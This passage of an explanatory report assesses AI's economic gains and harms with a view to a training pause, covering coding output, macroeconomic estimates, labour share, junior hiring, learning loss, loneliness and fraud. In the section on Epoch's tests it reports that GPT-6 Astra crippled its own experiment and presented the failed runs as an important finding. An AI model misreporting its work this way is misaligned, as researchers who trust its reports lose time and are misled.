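|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
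| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Counting lines of code would greatly overstate productivity, as programmers have known for decades.

The figure for pull requests is much higher than the 1.46 times that He and colleagues found, but the two groups of developers differ a lot. The GitHub data come from public projects, and the effects are larger for less active developers, who have more room to increase their output than full-time engineers do.

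Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. A simplified version of one stage, with equal weights, looks like this:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

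Here $X$ is the code coming in, $E$ is human effort and $Y$ is the finished output. An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. If $X$ and $E$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Doubling the code raises output by only 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by 26%. Raising output further requires more human effort or tools that also help with review and release. The weights are only illustrative, but the output of any such stage is limited if human effort stays fixed.

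Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. More new apps have appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, with little change on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four, and more of them didn't attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may be worth a lot even if only twelve people use it.

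Few AI experiments measure revenue, the final outcome for most businesses. In one field experiment that did, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice. Cruces and colleagues report that the assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit.

### Novices and experts

The average effect in Kenya combined gains for owners whose businesses had been doing well with losses for those who had been struggling. In customer support, the weakest workers gained the most from AI, so that pattern isn't a general rule.

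Its best recent support is Cruces and colleagues' own experiment. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now well behind the best models. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. They could earn up to about $18 depending on how well they did.

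With AI, less educated participants, who had completed less than half of a degree after high school, improved by 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 for more educated participants. The gap between the two groups fell by about three-quarters, from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139. Judging by the chat logs, the more educated participants still used the assistant somewhat better, for instance by writing more detailed prompts.

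Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so they had learned something from the exercise. But the education gap among those who had used AI widened again to 0.20. The questions came minutes after the task and concerned the same problem, so the scores provide little evidence about whether regular use builds or erodes skill.

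The task also suited AI because it took about twenty minutes, required no knowledge of a particular firm, and involved only information that was on the screen. A new accountant can get a good letter from a chatbot in similar conditions. But she may not know that the client had a dispute with the tax office three years ago, and the chatbot has no record of it.

Studies of programmers disagree about how gains from AI vary with experience. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues of over 30 million contributions from roughly 160,000 developers, which found that novices used AI the most but experienced programmers got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers.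 Managers gained the most in that study, perhaps because AI let people who had mostly stopped writing code start again.

Cui and colleagues have the stronger causal evidence because they randomised access. But they counted completed tasks inside large companies, where managers assign suitable work and senior colleagues can catch mistakes. A novice working alone on an open-source project has less of this oversight.

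The effect of AI tools seems to depend on whether the hard part of a job is producing an answer or judging one. In the Argentine experiment, the assistant could do much of the analysis and writing, which the less educated participants found hardest. In Kenya, a business owner had to decide which advice suited the shop, and bad advice could cost money. This explanation fits the studies fairly well, though none of them tested it directly. The effect could also change as AI improves. In a model by Benzell and Myers, cited by Cruces and colleagues, inequality between workers can rise at one level of AI capability and fall at another.

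### How much newer models add

Most of these studies compare people with and without AI, so they are more relevant to a ban on AI than to a pause in training new models. Two of the studies of programmers also examined what newer models added, and their results seem to conflict.

He and colleagues looked for an additional gain among AI users after each of three model releases, from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but found no significant one. Output rose as people used AI more, which would have continued under a training pause. The test was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and it couldn't detect improvements that reached everyone at once, such as better automated review.

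Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches and grew with each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. With all three generations, the increases were 180% and 30%. These figures suggest that if tools had been frozen at the autocomplete stage, developers would have produced roughly half as many commits but only about 15% fewer releases. A pause in training might have reduced output by less than that, because companies could have built better software around the old models.

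The two results are compatible if a new kind of tool matters more than a new version of an existing one. Agents could take on work that autocomplete couldn't, which raises $s$ in the formula. Several months of small improvements to agents may mostly raise $k$.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested how much more work the newest models could take over. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leading models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

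A score of 65% doesn't mean that a person saves 65% of the time the work takes, because someone still has to find and fix the errors, and the missing parts may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who trusted the report could lose more time than the AI had saved.

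Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch's test reflects the demanding standards of one small employer. It measures AI working alone, so a model that fails can still save its users a lot of time. Hong and colleagues expect a bigger economic effect once models pass the human standard on more tasks, because people can then hand over a task without repairing the result. This has happened so far with one task, basic chart-making. Epoch dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If models are close to the human standard on many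 tasks, a training pause could forgo much larger gains than those from past models would suggest.

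## From time saved to national income

Economists estimate AI's effect on a whole economy by adding up time savings like the accountant's across every kind of work. Their estimates range from a gain too small to notice to a doubling of recent productivity growth, even though several use the same formula.

### Adding up the tasks

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity becomes a little cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP, output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by the proportional saving times the activity's share of national income. Suppose business letters account for 2% of the economy's costs and AI makes them 10% cheaper to write. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2% fewer resources. Across many tasks, the gain is

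$$\Delta \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i c_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of task $i$ in national income and $c_i$ is the proportional saving on it.

This formula works only for small changes. If letters became almost free, they would make up a tiny share of costs, and making them even cheaper would add almost nothing to national income. The formula also covers only cheaper ways of making what the economy already makes. It leaves out new products and faster research, and therefore the explosive growth that some economists weigh against the risk of extinction.

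Daron Acemoglu, one of the signatories of the 2023 letter, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that within ten years AI would affect 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and cut their cost by an average of 14.4%:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

TFP would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07% a year.

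Each input is the product of two other figures. AI could in principle help with about 20% of work, and Acemoglu expected firms to find it profitable for 23% of that, which gives 4.6%. The trials with customer-support agents and professional writers suggested an average saving in labour costs of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, which gives a saving of 14.4% in total costs. He thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the trials covered tasks where good answers are easy to tell from bad ones. He expected smaller savings on work that depends on judgement and context.

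### Why other estimates are larger

The table changes one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time. The two 50% figures are only illustrations, while the 80% figure comes from an Anthropic estimate.

| Change to the inputs | Tasks affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI can help with 50% of work, not 20% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| AI is profitable on 50% of those tasks, not 23% | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
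| AI saves 80% of labour costs, not 27% | 4.6% | 43% | 2.0% |
| All three changes | 25% | 43% | 10.7% |

Changing any one input doesn't raise the gain much above 2%. But the inputs are multiplied together, so three optimistic estimates together raise the total sixteenfold, to about one percentage point a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the formula using their own reading of the evidence and got a median gain of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. They also made a simpler estimate, that AI would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year if it matched earlier technological revolutions. This second estimate assumes that AI will also turn out to be revolutionary.

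In November 2025 Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without Claude, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. Extrapolated to the whole economy, savings of that size would add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity for a decade. Anthropic doesn't offer this as a prediction, because the estimate ignores the pace of adoption and future improvements in the models.

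The 80% is the weakest part of the calculation. Conversation logs leave out the time people later spend checking the answer, and 27 minutes of checking per task would cut the saving to 50%. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two approaches, gives Anthropic's range as 0.7 to 1.8 points, so the company's figures vary a good deal with the assumptions.

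Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.66% is for total factor productivity (TFP), while Anthropic's 1.8% is for output per hour of labour. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more, which raises output per hour further. BNP Paribas reports that Acemoglu's estimate becomes a 1.1% gain in GDP once this extra investment is included. That is still a small fraction of Anthropic's figure, which would compound to almost 20% over ten years.

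Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is closer to the low end, projecting that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. It projects that growth will return almost to its old trend once adoption is complete. The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors projected AI's contribution from recent trends in investment in software, research, data and other intangible assets, rather than from tasks. According to the Canadian institute MS2Discovery's summary of his talk, their central estimate is up to one percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

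### Which inputs are out of date

Acemoglu's 23% figure is now the most outdated. He took it from research on image-recognition systems, which firms often had to custom-build at considerable expense, whereas a firm can start using a chatbot for the price of a subscription.

The 4.6% looks low too. By November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work. If they earn average pay and AI helps with about a ninth of what they do, it already affects 4.6% of work, which Acemoglu had expected to take ten years. The estimate that AI could help with 20% of work dates from 2023, before agents could take on programming tasks that last for hours.

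Evidence on the average saving is mixed. Programmers now produce far more code with AI, but the number of software releases has grown much less, and Epoch AI's staff still had to fix most of the best models' output. The 0.66% estimate is therefore probably too low by now, while the estimate of 1.8 points a year requires savings across the economy that researchers have so far found mainly in chat logs.

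### Why gains may arrive late

Even large time savings may take years to show up in national statistics. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), a review from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the productivity J-curve. When a technology such as electricity or computing arrives, firms first spend time and money reorganising around it. That work produces nothing they can sell immediately, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

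Suppose the accounting firm's forty staff each bill clients $100,000 a year, for a total of $4 million. The firm takes four of them off client work for a year to rebuild its procedures around AI. Billings and measured productivity fall by 10%, to $3.6 million in billings, even though the four are making something of lasting value. The next year all forty are back with clients and bill $4.4 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which is as misleading as the earlier fall, because the firm is 10% more productive than when it started.

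The J-curve is hard to confirm early because weak productivity growth today is consistent with both large gains later and little gain at all. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reports that the literature hasn't settled which to expect from AI. One possible test is whether firms that reorganised early pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same tools but didn't reorganise.

If the J-curve applies, much of the benefit of existing models is still to come, and firms could keep reorganising around those models during a training pause.

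### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for. A tenant who uses a free chatbot to write to her landlord adds nothing to it, and if she would otherwise have paid a lawyer, GDP is lower than it would have been.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) tried to measure this missing value in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They gave representative samples of American adults a choice between keeping their AI chatbots for a month and giving them up in return for a payment. Varying the payment shows how many people hold out at each price. The average user wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. With 115 million adult users by then, the annual value is

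$$115 \text{ million} \times \$124.50 \times 12 \approx \$172 \text{ billion}$$

or a little over half a percent of American GDP. The figure for July 2025 was $116 billion.

The median user wanted far less than the average, only $3.40 in 2025 and $11.40 in 2026. In a talk, Collis showed that 44% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while 12.2% would turn down $400. Because 12.2% of $400 is $49, that last group, about one user in eight, accounts for at least half of the $98 average.

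There are reasons to discount the $172 billion. People tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Those who use AI at work value it more, so adding this sum to the productivity gains would count some benefits twice. The choice experiments also measure what a chatbot is worth to its user, without subtracting any harm to others.

Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from existing users valuing the tools more, $20 billion from new users at the old valuation, and the rest from the interaction of the two. Better models may have raised the valuations, though people may also have found more uses for the tools they had. But between March and July 2026, a tracker from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab shows valuations slipping a little, with growth coming from new users. This is relevant to a training pause because it suggests that a few more months of model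 releases don't always make AI more valuable to the people who already use it.

### The American figures for 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This was nearly twice the second-quarter rate and up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI build-out.

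The share of that growth that comes from AI investment depends on how imports are treated. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put the contribution at 1.3 percentage points of recent growth. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gave a similar share.

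But GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. When a company installs $10 million of imported servers, investment and imports both rise by $10 million, and the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged. Net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer, compared with roughly $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

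The economist James Hamilton therefore called AI's net contribution "more modest" in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). A month later, Menzie Chinn used revised data in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) and found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His categories don't match AI perfectly, because they leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, and include computers that have nothing to do with AI. Still, AI's direct share of third-quarter growth was probably well below a third.

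AI's indirect effects both raise and lower GDP. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that gains in AI shares encouraged people to spend more, but he also thinks AI is crowding out other investment, partly by taking scarce construction workers. Spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not anyone benefits from the models it later runs.

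American output per hour is a better indicator of those benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that it grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, then raised the figure to 2.4% on 8 December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but only close to its long-run average of 2.2% since 1947.

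It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the recovery is due to AI. The December revision of 0.3 points was more than four times the annual effect that Acemoglu predicted, so the effect he predicted would be too small to detect in them. Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had raised its estimate of the growth rate for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because it found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought.

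An AI effect of a full point a year would be easier to see, but other causes can have effects just as large. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the faster growth from late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. Few firms used generative AI in the following year, so something else must have started the acceleration. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring, according to Roytburg. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with greater efficiency and better matching of workers to jobs.

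The data put a rough ceiling on AI's contribution to productivity growth so far. If AI had added Anthropic's 1.8 percentage points to the previous cycle's 1.5% growth rate, productivity would have grown by 3.3% over the past year, but it grew by 2.4%. The 1.8 points are a ten-year average, however, so the gains could still be smaller in the early years.

### Who gets the gain

At the accounting firm, twenty chatbot users who each save three hours a week free up 60 hours, worth $3,000 at $50 an hour. The owners keep this gain if the firm takes on more clients at the same fees or cuts staff. If rival firms have the same chatbot, competition may push fees down, which benefits clients. Staff who are hard to replace may win higher pay or shorter weeks. The chatbot's supplier takes part of the gain through the subscription, and can charge more if the firm has no good alternative.

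Collis estimated that users received 93% of the gains from consumer chatbots in 2024, by comparing $97 billion of value to users with about $7 billion of American revenue for the suppliers. Businesses may not keep such a large share for long. The software company that set out to double its output increased its monthly spending on Claude Code twentyfold in nine months. Chip makers are also well placed to gain, as prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to Baker.

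AI can also move income from workers to owners without making the economy much richer. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no gain in productivity. If a junior accountant prepares a tax return for $50 and software can do it for $50, the firm saves nothing by switching, but the $50 goes to the software's owner instead of the accountant. The gain comes later, if better software does the job for $5. A training pause could delay that better software while firms kept replacing workers with the software they already had.

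Labour's share of US nonfarm business output was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began keeping records in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which less than half of the country's income goes to workers. Workers' share can fall while their pay rises, if output rises faster. Over the year, real hourly compensation rose by 0.7% and output per hour by 2.4%.

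Most of the fall in labour's share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share began to fall in 2001, after decades between 60% and 65%. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So roughly seven to ten of the 11 points lost since 2000 were lost before AI tools were common. Other causes, such as weak hiring, also contributed to the remaining one to four points, so AI can explain only part of them.

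The latest drop in labour's share was quick, from 53.7% to 52.7% between the first and third quarters of 2026, and AI may have contributed by raising profits at the companies that sell it. Daco notes that large firms have gained first in almost every technological revolution, and thinks labour's share could fall below 50% if the gains stay concentrated. Roytburg points out that wages rose in the 1990s once cheaper software had spread through the economy, but sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable.

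## Harms that come with use

Estimates of time saved and income gained leave out most of the harm that AI tools do. They don't count the losses of a graduate who can't find a first job because a chatbot now drafts the letters new hires used to write, or of a pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice.

### Three tests for a harm

To judge whether a pause would reduce a harm, it helps to know who bears the harm, whether people can undo it, and whether it grows with the number of users or with how capable the model is.

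The total harm from a tool is the number of users multiplied by the average harm per user. Slower adoption keeps the number of users down. A training pause lets that number keep rising and prevents only the increases or decreases in harm per user that stronger models would bring. If a chatbot does ten dollars of harm per user each year and grows from one million to two million users during a training pause, the annual harm doubles to 20 million dollars without any new model.

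Some harms depend mainly on what the strongest available model can do, and the number of users hardly matters. If a model lets one criminal break into a hospital's network, the harm is much the same however many other people use that model for homework.

Users can weigh a harm against the benefit if they bear the harm themselves and notice it, but they have little reason to weigh harms that fall on other people. The harder a harm is to undo, the stronger the case for slowing down before anyone knows its full size. For example, a bookkeeper can correct a wrong invoice the next day but can't get back five years in which he learned nothing. A delay only postpones a harm, though, unless someone uses the time, such as by retraining one group of workers before the next group needs it.

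### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed American evidence on lost jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations in five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a language model could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks. They compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

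They saw no general wave of job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their numbers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace, it would stand at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, a shortfall of

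$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

This 19% shortfall, the paper's headline figure, arose because firms hired fewer young people. It doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. The shortfall has widened from 15% in the data up to July 2025.

The losses cluster in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage records, people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. Employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly work through tasks with it. This difference is the best clue that AI is part of the cause, though Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

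Interest rates are a common rival explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The three economists had already argued against it in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). In the August revision of the main paper, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 17.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes this gap to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

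Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about nine points, which is only borderline significant. This adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, or a real confounder, if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills. The payroll data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

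Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and they have since lost about 30. The end of the boom explains the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by the time ChatGPT appeared, but not the roughly 17 points that followed.

### Why the employment studies disagree

Danish records show no comparable damage. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official employment records. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 exposed occupations. In the March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers had reorganised tasks, and some adopters had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

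Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. When someone never gets hired, no worker's earnings or hours fall. Fewer junior hires would lower a workplace's total hours, but perhaps only slightly. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19% shortfall in their numbers would reduce total employment by less than 2%, a drop the Danish estimates can't rule out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* also reports no effect in early-career jobs.

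The studies also use different comparison groups. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, so they risk blaming AI for anything else that has hurt office work. Studies that compare firms using AI with firms that don't can miss some of its effect on hiring. If a firm without AI also stops hiring juniors because it expects to buy a tool next year, the comparison shows no difference between the two firms.

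The ADP data run a year and a half longer than the Danish results, which end two years after ChatGPT's launch. This explains less of the difference between their findings than one might expect, because the ADP gap between the most and least exposed occupations had already reached 13.2 points by 2024.

The choice of data matters more. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the same gap for the same years is only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than average, and the panel includes only firms that survived throughout. If small new firms are hiring the graduates whom big ones turn away, those hires would not appear in the payroll records.

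Findings from a second government survey, the Current Population Survey, are mixed. According to the literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the survey. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. The resulting contrast is −0.127, a relative decline of roughly 12% to 13%. But the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, so the contrast comes mostly from changes in the comparison groups. In the earlier episodes the paper examines, employment in exposed jobs fell for older workers too, so the current age gap is unusual.

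Researchers also still disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and weak hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that it explains much of the link. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors still find a link to AI after adjusting for remote work. The two causes are hard to separate because firms that took up remote work were also quicker to adopt AI.

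Junior hiring at larger American firms appears to have fallen, and AI is probably one cause. The share due to AI could be well below 19%. The harm falls on applicants, who had no say in the firm's decision to buy a chatbot. Even if firms resume hiring, a graduate who has spent three years in unrelated work may not recover the lost start. A training pause wouldn't restore these jobs, because firms made the cuts with models they already have, but it could stop newer models from taking over more of the tasks juniors still do.

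### What people learn when AI does the work

The juniors who do get hired still have to learn the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how AI affects learning, with 52 software developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library few of them were likely to know. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

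The group with AI scored 17% lower than the group without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives average scores of around 50% with AI and 65% without, so the 17% is probably closer to a difference in percentage points than to a proportional one. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, too small a difference to count as a speed-up. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

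Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic, watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Groups that asked for explanations, or only asked about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. The highest-scoring group had the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it, which took 24 minutes on average. Groups that relied on the assistant to write or repair their code without trying to understand it averaged between 24% and 39%. These averages are rough because there were only 26 AI users across the six patterns. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

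*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with simpler tasks and 1,222 people. In three experiments, the researchers gave about half the participants a GPT-5 assistant for a series of fraction problems or reading questions, then removed it without warning for the last three questions. The table compares how both groups did on those questions.

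| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The losses in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first figure is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three practice problems, and weak participants with AI passed that filter easily. When they instead screened people with a test before the experiment, the effect more than halved, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

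Participants received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, so they lost no money by skipping a question. A higher skip rate may therefore show only that people resent doing by hand what a machine did for them a minute earlier, which is very different from giving up on a difficult client. The tests also came immediately after participants lost access to the AI, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

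The evidence that better-designed tools avoid the loss is promising but limited. In the second experiment, the 61% of participants with AI who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. But again, participants had chosen how to use the AI. Liu and colleagues describe better evidence from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor only partly reduced the harm.

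AI can also leave people knowing more, as it did with the less educated participants in the Argentine experiment. They had to write a diagnosis and a proposal, which may have made them read what the assistant wrote. A person who types "answer?" can copy a fraction without reading the rest of the response.

The harm depends at least as much on how people use a tool as on how capable it is. A pause in training would leave today's answer-giving tools in use. A more capable model could make the problem worse if people see less reason to understand answers that are nearly always right, but it could also be a better tutor. Users bear most of the loss but may not notice it, because the assistant is there whenever they work.

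### Loneliness

Chatbots may also take the place of other people. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

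Gallup's researchers warn that the survey can't show whether AI makes people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to try it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, that half of the lonely use an AI companion, and that 230 of the other 800 do too. Then 330 people, or 33%, have a companion, as in the survey. Loneliness affects 30% of them, compared with 15% of everyone else. People with AI companions would be twice as likely to be lonely, even though the companions hadn't caused any loneliness.

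Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. In the same study, young people's wellbeing was more closely tied to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026). A teenager with an unsafe home, for example, may be lonely and may also find a chatbot easier to talk to than her parents.

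A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Their working time, mood and general wellbeing didn't change noticeably.

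Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of these people, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they weren't using it as a friend. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. At the accounting firm, a trainee who asks a chatbot about a tax rule doesn't walk over to a colleague's desk. The colleague loses a conversation too, so some of this harm may fall on people who don't use AI.

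The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in. People who expected to feel better without their phones and chatbots might report that they did. The trial also required everyone to accept $40 a week to give up AI, which excludes those who depend on it most. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey. Zhao and colleagues found larger effects among people who had held an account longer, but found no effects that depended on daily hours of use.

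If the result holds up, this harm grows with the number of users and could appear even with quite weak models, since a chatbot only has to answer well enough that users don't ask a person instead. It also seems easy to undo, since two weeks were enough to reduce it.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (April 2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes the bureau's first count of losses to AI-assisted crime. More than 22,000 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts losses to all reported internet crime at $20.9 billion, so AI had a known part in about 4% of the money lost.

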